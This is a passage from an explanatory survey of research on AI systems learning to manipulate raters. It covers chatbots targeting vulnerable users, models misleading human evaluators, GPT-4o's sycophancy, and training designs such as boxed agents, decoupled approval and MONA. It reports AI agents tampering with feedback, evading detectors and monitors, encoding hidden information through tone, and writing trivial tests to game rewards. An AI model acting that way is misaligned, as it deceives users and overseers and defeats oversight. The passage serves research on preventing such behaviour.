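In the first experiments, every user in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, though most people would not. The researchers therefore mixed two kinds of user. Notes shown to the model described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and others as independent. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

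The way training picked its examples may partly explain why so few users were enough. If every conversation with the vulnerable 2% of users ranked in the top sixteenth (6.25%) of all conversations, they would make up almost a third of the positive examples. A company that trains on thumbs-up clicks could face a similar imbalance if its most easily pleased users click most often.

The model could learn to target vulnerable users without a description of anyone's character. In one version, the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called users gullible. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

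Such targeting exploits differences between users without changing the users, much as a recommender does when it shows each reader what they already like. It also makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

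The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasons before answering. In one case, the model justified telling a user to go back to a drug partly by the need to "keep him coming back to therapy", though training had never rewarded a user's return. This remark is weak evidence that the model had a goal beyond the conversation. The instructions had told the model to keep looking for deeper motives, which may have led it to invent one, and Williams and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind may not reflect what really produces a model's answers.

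### Two attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into each round of training. This did little in therapy conversations, even when the safety examples made up to 75% of the data. The examples did improve the models' scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

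Researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before another model was trained on them. They tried guiding this filter with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy conversations, the filter removed the obvious cases, but training on the borderline ones that remained still led the model to encourage harmful behaviour.

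In the booking environment, the filter backfired. It stopped the model from lying about bookings, which was the plainest form of exploitation and one that users would eventually have discovered anyway. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which works by changing what they want. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had explicitly told it that users could not see the errors and that hiding an error was deceptive.

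It is unclear how widely this pattern holds. A model trained on action advice also lied consistently about bookings, so some of the behaviour did carry over to new tasks. But *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared six leading models and found that a model's tendency to manipulate in one task hardly predicted its tendency in another.

### Misleading real evaluators

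Real people might be harder to fool than simulated users. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with experienced evaluators who earned more for correct judgements.

The study used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Thirty-five people evaluated the answers and ten evaluated the programs. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

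Wen and colleagues used substitutes for these people during training. For the passages, they fitted one reward model to earlier human judgements of similar arguments and another to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests in the original set, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

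Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were barely more correct:

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

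With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence, picked misleading fragments from the passage and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. The faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, only the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests, although it passed just 26.8% of the full set and the original model's program passed 58.3%.

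The models learned to exploit the substitutes for human evaluators used in training, and what they learned also worked on real evaluators. They could not have learned to gain from changing these people, because training credited each output only with its own reward and no evaluator's judgement went back into training. The evaluators had not become careless either. Each saw a given question only once, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, 558 seconds compared with 540.

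The flawed reward seems to have been the cause, because models rewarded for correct answers misled people far less often when they were wrong. The time limits may have made the effect larger, since three minutes is short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. But many real ratings come from people who spend even less time, and developers who spot-check outputs may be fooled in the same way. Wen and colleagues also tried detecting misleading outputs from a model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these models.

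### What real users reward

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on real users' reactions, and people then gave it more hearts in a live test. Each heart was attached to a single reply, so training could not directly credit a reply for hearts the user gave to later ones. The reward model also sometimes marked down justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of the reward model's training data, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

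The live test randomly assigned people to versions of the chatbot, which is good evidence that the trained versions caused the extra hearts. It doesn't show whether users preferred the new replies or had become more willing to give hearts in general. Researchers could check this by giving every group the same version afterwards. If people who had used the bubblier version still gave more hearts, that version had probably changed them.

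In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what users reward but did not train a model on it. They used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that an answer could leave users with false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

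In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who rate an answer straight away can't report regret they only feel later. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred riskier answers. These findings support the claim that ordinary ratings can reward harmful influence, but the researchers did not test whether training on such ratings would increase that influence.

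The share of rated conversations with such risks also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues suggest that different people may have been giving feedback, or that users may have come to trust AI more. A change in who gave feedback would be covariate shift, while greater trust could produce concept shift, but we cannot tell from the data whether Claude's own behaviour caused either.

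### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how user feedback can mislead a company both when it trains a model and when it decides whether to release it. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and started to withdraw it four days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably increased the sycophancy further. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the feedback reward contributed.

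Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the users' positive response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The user tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, so the ratings helped both to train the model and to approve it. A model that learns in training to exploit these ratings will also score higher on a test that counts them, which makes the test a poor check on the training. The testers who noticed a problem were judging the model in a different way.

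GPT‑4o's flattery looks like exploitation of real users. OpenAI described training that rated each response, and the flattery was evident within days, which left little time for users' standards to change. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

That could discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But if long-term satisfaction entered the reward, training could also favour answers that make users easier to satisfy, as in the three-answer example earlier. Measuring how users fared, such as whether the advice they followed worked out, would be less vulnerable to this than asking whether they were still satisfied.

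### Overseers who lose their skills

The studies with the clearest evidence of trained manipulation did not measure lasting change in overseers. The loop Mitchell and colleagues describe starts with such a change, which training might then reinforce.

The first part of their argument has considerable support. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite recent studies in which people who used AI lost skills, became less vigilant or took a fluent style as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of the other evidence is weaker, including programmers' own reports of boredom and an early study of brain activity during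 essay writing.

These effects can change an overseer even if training never rewarded an agent for causing them. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that training made outputs more misleading while the evaluators tried as hard as before.

The second part of the argument remains conjecture, since Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment in which an agent learned from the approvals of tired or deskilled reviewers. They propose tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident and easier to skim as its reviewers show more signs of fatigue. A correlation would be a useful warning but would not show that training caused it. Researchers could test that by training one agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then having the same fresh reviewers judge both agents' work.

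People may not adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while they try to follow a long plan. Adaptation also depends on people finding out what they missed. Programmers can learn to check more carefully if their software crashes the next day, but reviewers who never hear about their mistakes may only become more confident.

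### No demonstration across episodes

None of these experiments shows a language model learning to change a rater to benefit in later episodes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked, which is different from trying to change it.

The experiments are only weak evidence that such learning cannot happen, because none was designed to reward it. In Williams and colleagues' work, credit stopped at the end of each conversation, and the next was with a different user. Researchers could use this set-up to compare short and long credit, as described earlier, if the same simulated user returned for a second conversation with standards that depended on the first.

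In such a simulation, users' standards would still change according to a rule the researchers wrote. It could show that a model can learn this strategy through training, but measuring how easily real users' standards change would require a study of people who return to the same assistant.

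## Training designs meant to remove the incentive

Training teaches an agent to change its overseer only if some later feedback counts towards the action that changed them. Researchers have proposed several ways to break this link, including shutting the overseer in a room with the agent, asking the overseer about an action the agent did not take, and replacing later rewards with the overseer's forecast. Each of these leaves some kinds of influence in place and limits what the agent can learn to do.

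### A sealed room

Michael Cohen predicts in his magic-box argument that advanced agents will seize control of their reward. He had earlier helped design Boxed Myopic AI, an agent with no reason to seek power in the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter introduced the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and described it more fully in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

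The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

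Each episode $i$ has $m$ steps. At step $j$, the agent acts to maximise the reward still to come in that episode:

$$E\Big[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\Big]$$

Even if the agent persuaded the operator to make the company's grading guidelines more generous, the operator could change them only after leaving the room, when the episode's rewards are already fixed. The new guidelines would raise rewards only in later episodes, which don't count toward the sum the agent maximizes. For the same reason, a plan to gain money, allies or computers outside the room would not increase that sum.

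Influencing the operator inside the room can still increase the agent's reward, because the operator keeps giving rewards until the door opens. If the manager from the earlier example spent both weeks in the room as one episode, the agent would still do better by first arguing against testing. It would also have reason to flatter the manager and hide mistakes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to offer convincing solutions, but has an incentive to offer correct ones only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference.

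They consider deception tolerable because people can deal with it by trial and error. If a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can go in and ask for the best argument that the next proposal will fail. Blackmail concerns them more, since the agent could demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside. But the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. Both replies depend on the operator leaving with sound judgement. An operator whom the agent had thoroughly won over would see no threat to resist, and might not look for a fault in the solution.

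One variant is meant to remove the agent's incentive to mislead the operator. At the end of an episode, the operator states a probability $c$ that some event will happen. The agent's score is $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it doesn't. If the event has a 50% chance, persuading the operator to state 90% gives the agent an expected score of about −1.20, while leaving the operator at 50% gives about −0.69. This variant still needs the room, because outside it the agent could gain by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

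### What the boxed agent has to believe

Outside influence is useless to the boxed agent, but the agent has to learn this. It considers many world-models, or hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and normally plans with the most probable one. The reward is the number the operator types in one world-model and the number stored in the computer's memory in another, and somebody could alter the stored number after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever altered it, both models fit the agent's experience equally well, and an agent that adopted the second might try to get someone to alter it.

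Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models that use little memory during an episode. A model's initial weight is roughly proportional to $\beta^{\text{memory}}$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, each extra bit halves the weight. A model in which outside events can affect the episode's reward needs memory to track those events during the episode, while a model without that influence can use less by holding the outside world fixed until the door opens.

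The safety proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model of the first kind needs more memory than the true one. If so, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. As preliminary evidence for this assumption, the researchers looked at successful programs for ten standard test environments and found that larger environments generally went with larger networks. This falls short of showing that a model of a room and its surroundings needs more memory than a model of the room alone.

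The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, before then, the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A second person, the mentor, can teach it this by choosing its actions in some episodes. The agent calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, so the requests become rare as its uncertainty shrinks. In the limit, it provably earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

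Nobody can run this algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternative worlds. The proofs require the true world-model to be among those the agent considers, and since nobody knows which model is true, the agent has to consider an enormous range of them. The room would be easier to build. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums in between and a metal cage to block radio signals, and they say the cost is well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

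The algorithm has myopic cognition by definition, because it computes the plan that maximises the current episode's reward. A practical substitute would probably be a trained network, and myopic training does not guarantee that a network will optimise only for the current episode's reward.

### Asking about a different action

Decoupled approval deals with influence that is rewarded immediately. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by making them more inclined to give high ratings.

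In their method, the agent's policy independently picks two actions at each step. The agent carries out one, and the overseer judges the other, called the query. Training makes the query more or less likely based only on that judgement, with no weight on later steps.

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The overseer's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but if the agent tampers, it adds 5 to whatever judgement the computer records next:

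| | Overseer judges working | Overseer judges tampering |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent tampers** | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary approval training gets approval scores just for the action the agent took, so it uses only the 1 at the top left and the 5 at the bottom right, which makes tampering look better by 4. Decoupled approval uses all four combinations, and in each row working scores 1 more than tampering.

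The general calculation resembles the one for the daily dilemma. Let $p$ be the probability of tampering, set by one parameter as before, and let $C$ be the amount that tampering adds. With true approvals $\delta_W$ for working and $\delta_T$ for tampering, ordinary approval training moves the parameter on average by

$$p(1-p)\,(\delta_T + C - \delta_W)$$

Under decoupled approval, the agent tampers with probability $p$ whichever action the overseer is judging. The expected score of both queries therefore rises by $pC$, and the average update is

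$$p(1-p)\,\big[(\delta_T + pC) - (\delta_W + pC)\big] = p(1-p)\,(\delta_T - \delta_W)$$

The bonus $C$ cancels out. With the numbers in the table, ordinary training pushes towards tampering by $4p(1-p)$, and decoupled training pushes away from it by $p(1-p)$. Uesato and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policy gradients with any number of actions.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. This is a fair description of an overseer who has become more generous about everything, but a poor one of an overseer who has come to believe something in particular. Suppose that sending selective reports convinces a reviewer that selective reports are acceptable, and so adds 5 only to judgements of selective reports. With the same true approvals, the average update becomes

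$$p(1-p)\,(0 + 5p - 1)$$

This is negative when $p$ is below 0.2 and positive when it is above 0.2, so training would discourage selective reports while they were rare and encourage them once they were common. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". They suspect that decoupled approval can still prevent tampering if the agent is unlikely enough to choose these actions, but they leave the proof to future work.

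Written answers are also harder to decouple than physical actions. An overseer can judge a proposal to move a block before anyone moves it, but has to read a persuasive answer to judge it, and may be persuaded in the process. Decoupling keeps the answer the agent gave from inflating its own rating, but the answer under review can still manipulate the overseer.

### Whether myopia alone is enough

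Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where an agent gathers apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can corrupt it by pushing or throwing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

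The overseer was a network trained earlier on the true rewards. It could identify which actions helped to gather apples, but it was not designed to penalize tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
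| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards, beyond the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agents trained on ordinary approval were as myopic as the decoupled ones and had the same overseer, yet they tampered two to three times as often. They tampered when a block lay on their way to the apples but did not seek blocks out. Decoupling with policy gradients cut the tampering rate to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain by moving the blocks and presumably knocked into them by accident.

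The larger drop, from 78% to 26% or 18%, suggests that myopic training prevented most of the tampering. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the standard agent also learned from rewards instead of approvals. Each figure averages only two training runs, though the two runs differed by less than three percentage points for every agent except the standard one.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that myopic training may be enough if every opportunity to tamper lies far from the best route through the task. An agent that reports to a person can rarely stay far from such opportunities, because each report goes to the person who will judge it. For such an agent, the 18% and 26% figures seem more relevant than the hope that it will never come across a block.

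The researchers also tried to detect tampering and penalise it. Their detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate test agent. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector. The filtered chatbots got around their filter in a similar way when they stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them.

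Decoupled approval takes little extra programming, but the overseer's job is hard, because they have to judge actions that nobody carries out and so never see the results. The theory assumes these judgements are accurate enough for an agent to get the best long-term result by following them one step at a time. The simulated overseer met this condition and supplied feedback for about 100 million steps. People could not supply that much feedback, though Uesato and colleagues point to related approval methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of it.

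### MONA's objective

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It has no separate query and relies on the overseer's foresight. In situation $s_i$, Farquhar and colleagues train the agent to choose the action

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\,\big[\,r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and the approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the discounted sum of all later rewards in place of $r^A$.

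Farquhar and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to work out which incentives remain under MONA. Later rewards do not count towards an action, so the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the current reward and approval, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

### Trivial tests and hidden nationality

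In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, worked on short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a solution, and another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct. The original model then wrote the solution and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the solution passed.

Suppose the grader gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the model's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The experiment gave the grader's score a tenth of the weight of the pass rate, so thorough tests would earn a total of 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 and trivial ones 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits these totals to the test-writing step and so favours trivial tests, whereas MONA credits that step with only the 0.09 or 0.08 and so favours thorough ones.

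This is roughly what happened across ten runs of each method. David Lindner, one of the researchers, described to Filan a typical trick in which the model wrote only a test that an empty list should give zero, then wrote a program that always returned zero. The ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both kinds of agent received a reward for each step, so rewarding each step did not prevent the trick when training also passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

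Filan asked why MONA's agents did not write trivial tests anyway, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner thought the main reason was that the grader, although told to check correctness, also scored thorough tests slightly higher. Without that preference, MONA would not push the model towards either kind, and the outcome would depend on the model's existing habits. MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests, but it apparently still needed an overseer, however imperfect, that slightly favoured good ones. The researchers did not test a grader that rewarded correctness alone.

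In the second experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers had arranged the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time.

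The ordinary agents scored higher than they could have without knowing the nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to convey the nationality through tone. For applicants with the same income and expenses, one rewrite noted a Welsh applicant's low debt ratio, while the other warned that an English applicant had very little left to spend. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. MONA's agents scored about as well as cash flow allowed, and the swap didn't affect their scores.

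In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the monitor rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agents still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The model apparently tended to avoid the subject even before this training, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor taught it to hide things. The comparison between the two training methods is unaffected, because both kinds of agent faced the same monitor.

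### Longer tasks and approval that looks ahead too well

The third experiment used a small grid world, which allowed longer tasks than the researchers could manage with language models. An agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one block and then push in both. With a one-step horizon and approval based on the intended behaviour, the agent pushed in one block and stopped. As the horizon lengthened, it learned to cover the camera.

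The researchers then added noise to the approval to make it less accurate. One-step agents did worse at the task, and a somewhat longer horizon helped. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn the trick. Designers of larger systems may find it harder to choose such a horizon, since they may not know which tricks are possible.

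Better forecasts can also bring the problem back. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval for each rewrite on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after receiving it. The agent being trained was still myopic and could not cooperate with its own future self, but it learned to convey nationality through tone because the fixed copy detected the hint. This is why the overseer has to predict the results of an action instead of observing them. Farquhar and colleagues mention that a very good forecaster could cause similar trouble, as when traders in a prediction market notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score without telling the overseer why.

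An auction experiment, which the researchers left out of their main results, was inconclusive. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents trained the ordinary way tried this but went back to competing, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Why a single step can still mislead

MONA rewards an action for how good it looks at the time, so an action that looks better than it is still gets too much reward. In the programming experiment, the model could write a solution that just listed the expected output for each of its tests. Lindner said this sometimes happened under MONA, though more often under ordinary training, and that the team discouraged it by penalizing long programs. Flattery is another trick that takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent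 it.

They argue that designers can catch such tricks more easily because an agent has fewer ways to mislead someone in one step than in ten. It also can't gradually lead the overseer into situations they don't understand. This is a reasonable argument for keeping steps short, but a single step can still do harm, as when Williams and colleagues' chatbots encouraged gambling in one-turn conversations.

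The protection therefore depends on what designers count as a step. If a step is one reply, MONA gives an agent no reason to use its first reply to make the second easier to approve. If a step is a whole day's conversation, the agent can gain by using earlier replies to make later ones that day easier to approve. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately.

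The drawback is that an agent trained with MONA won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise as good. The standard example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at first but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it, because no human overseer would have approved. In theory, MONA can improve on a human expert, and the agent will do at least as well as the expert if the approval for each action matches the future reward the expert would earn after it. The experiments provide little evidence of how much capability MONA gives up, because in all three environments the extra reward from ordinary training came from behaviour nobody wanted.

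### The same returning user

An agent might keep a shop's accounts and remember earlier conversations. Every morning, the owner asks it several questions and rates the replies. The agent can cover up an error in that day's figures with a confident summary. It can also persuade the owner that checking receipts is a waste of time, which would make the owner easier to please for the rest of the morning and perhaps from then on.

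| Design | Covering up an error in one reply | Lowering standards for later replies today | Lowering standards for tomorrow | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed Myopic AI | Can pay | Can pay | No incentive | Any work outside the room |
| Decoupled approval | Can pay if the judged reply misleads | No incentive | No incentive | Feedback on how advice turned out |
| MONA, one reply per step | Can pay | No incentive | No incentive | Good plans the owner can't foresee |

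The boxed agent would treat each morning as an episode. The owner would have to sit in the sealed room with it, and the agent could not send an invoice or look up a bank balance. It could still use everything it remembered from earlier mornings, including which kinds of bad news the owner dislikes.

Under decoupled approval, the agent would give the owner one reply and ask them to judge another. If the reply they received led the owner to judge everything more generously, the agent would gain nothing. But the owner would be judging advice they had never followed, so they could not report that it had lost them money.

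MONA would let the owner judge the reply they received, as long as they did so before learning how it turned out. Useful notes would earn approval only if the owner could see at the time why they might help later. A note that the owner skims long reports could look sensible and still help the agent hide an error in one a week later.

None of these designs prevents the owner from changing as a side effect, and if the owner becomes more lenient, training on their judgements will favour less careful work. An accountant who had not read the earlier conversations could give more independent approval, but this would cost more.

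An outer loop, such as choosing between versions based on a month's ratings, could also restore the incentive. Krueger and colleagues designed context swapping to address this kind of selection, which these three methods do not address. Uesato and colleagues say it can be hard to tell what a system is really optimising, partly because optimisers can work on several time scales.

### Use by developers

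The papers behind these designs describe theory and experiments, not commercial products. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train then-current systems with MONA, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could usually detect and correct their tricks. They recommended more monitoring first, except perhaps where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. They also warned developers who train a system against a monitor not to credit early steps with later rewards unless they are willing to tolerate hidden reasoning.

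Cursor's Tab, which learns mainly from the programmer's immediate response, already resembles a simple form of MONA. Farquhar and colleagues note that some tasks need no forward-looking approval. Suggesting the next edit may be one of them.
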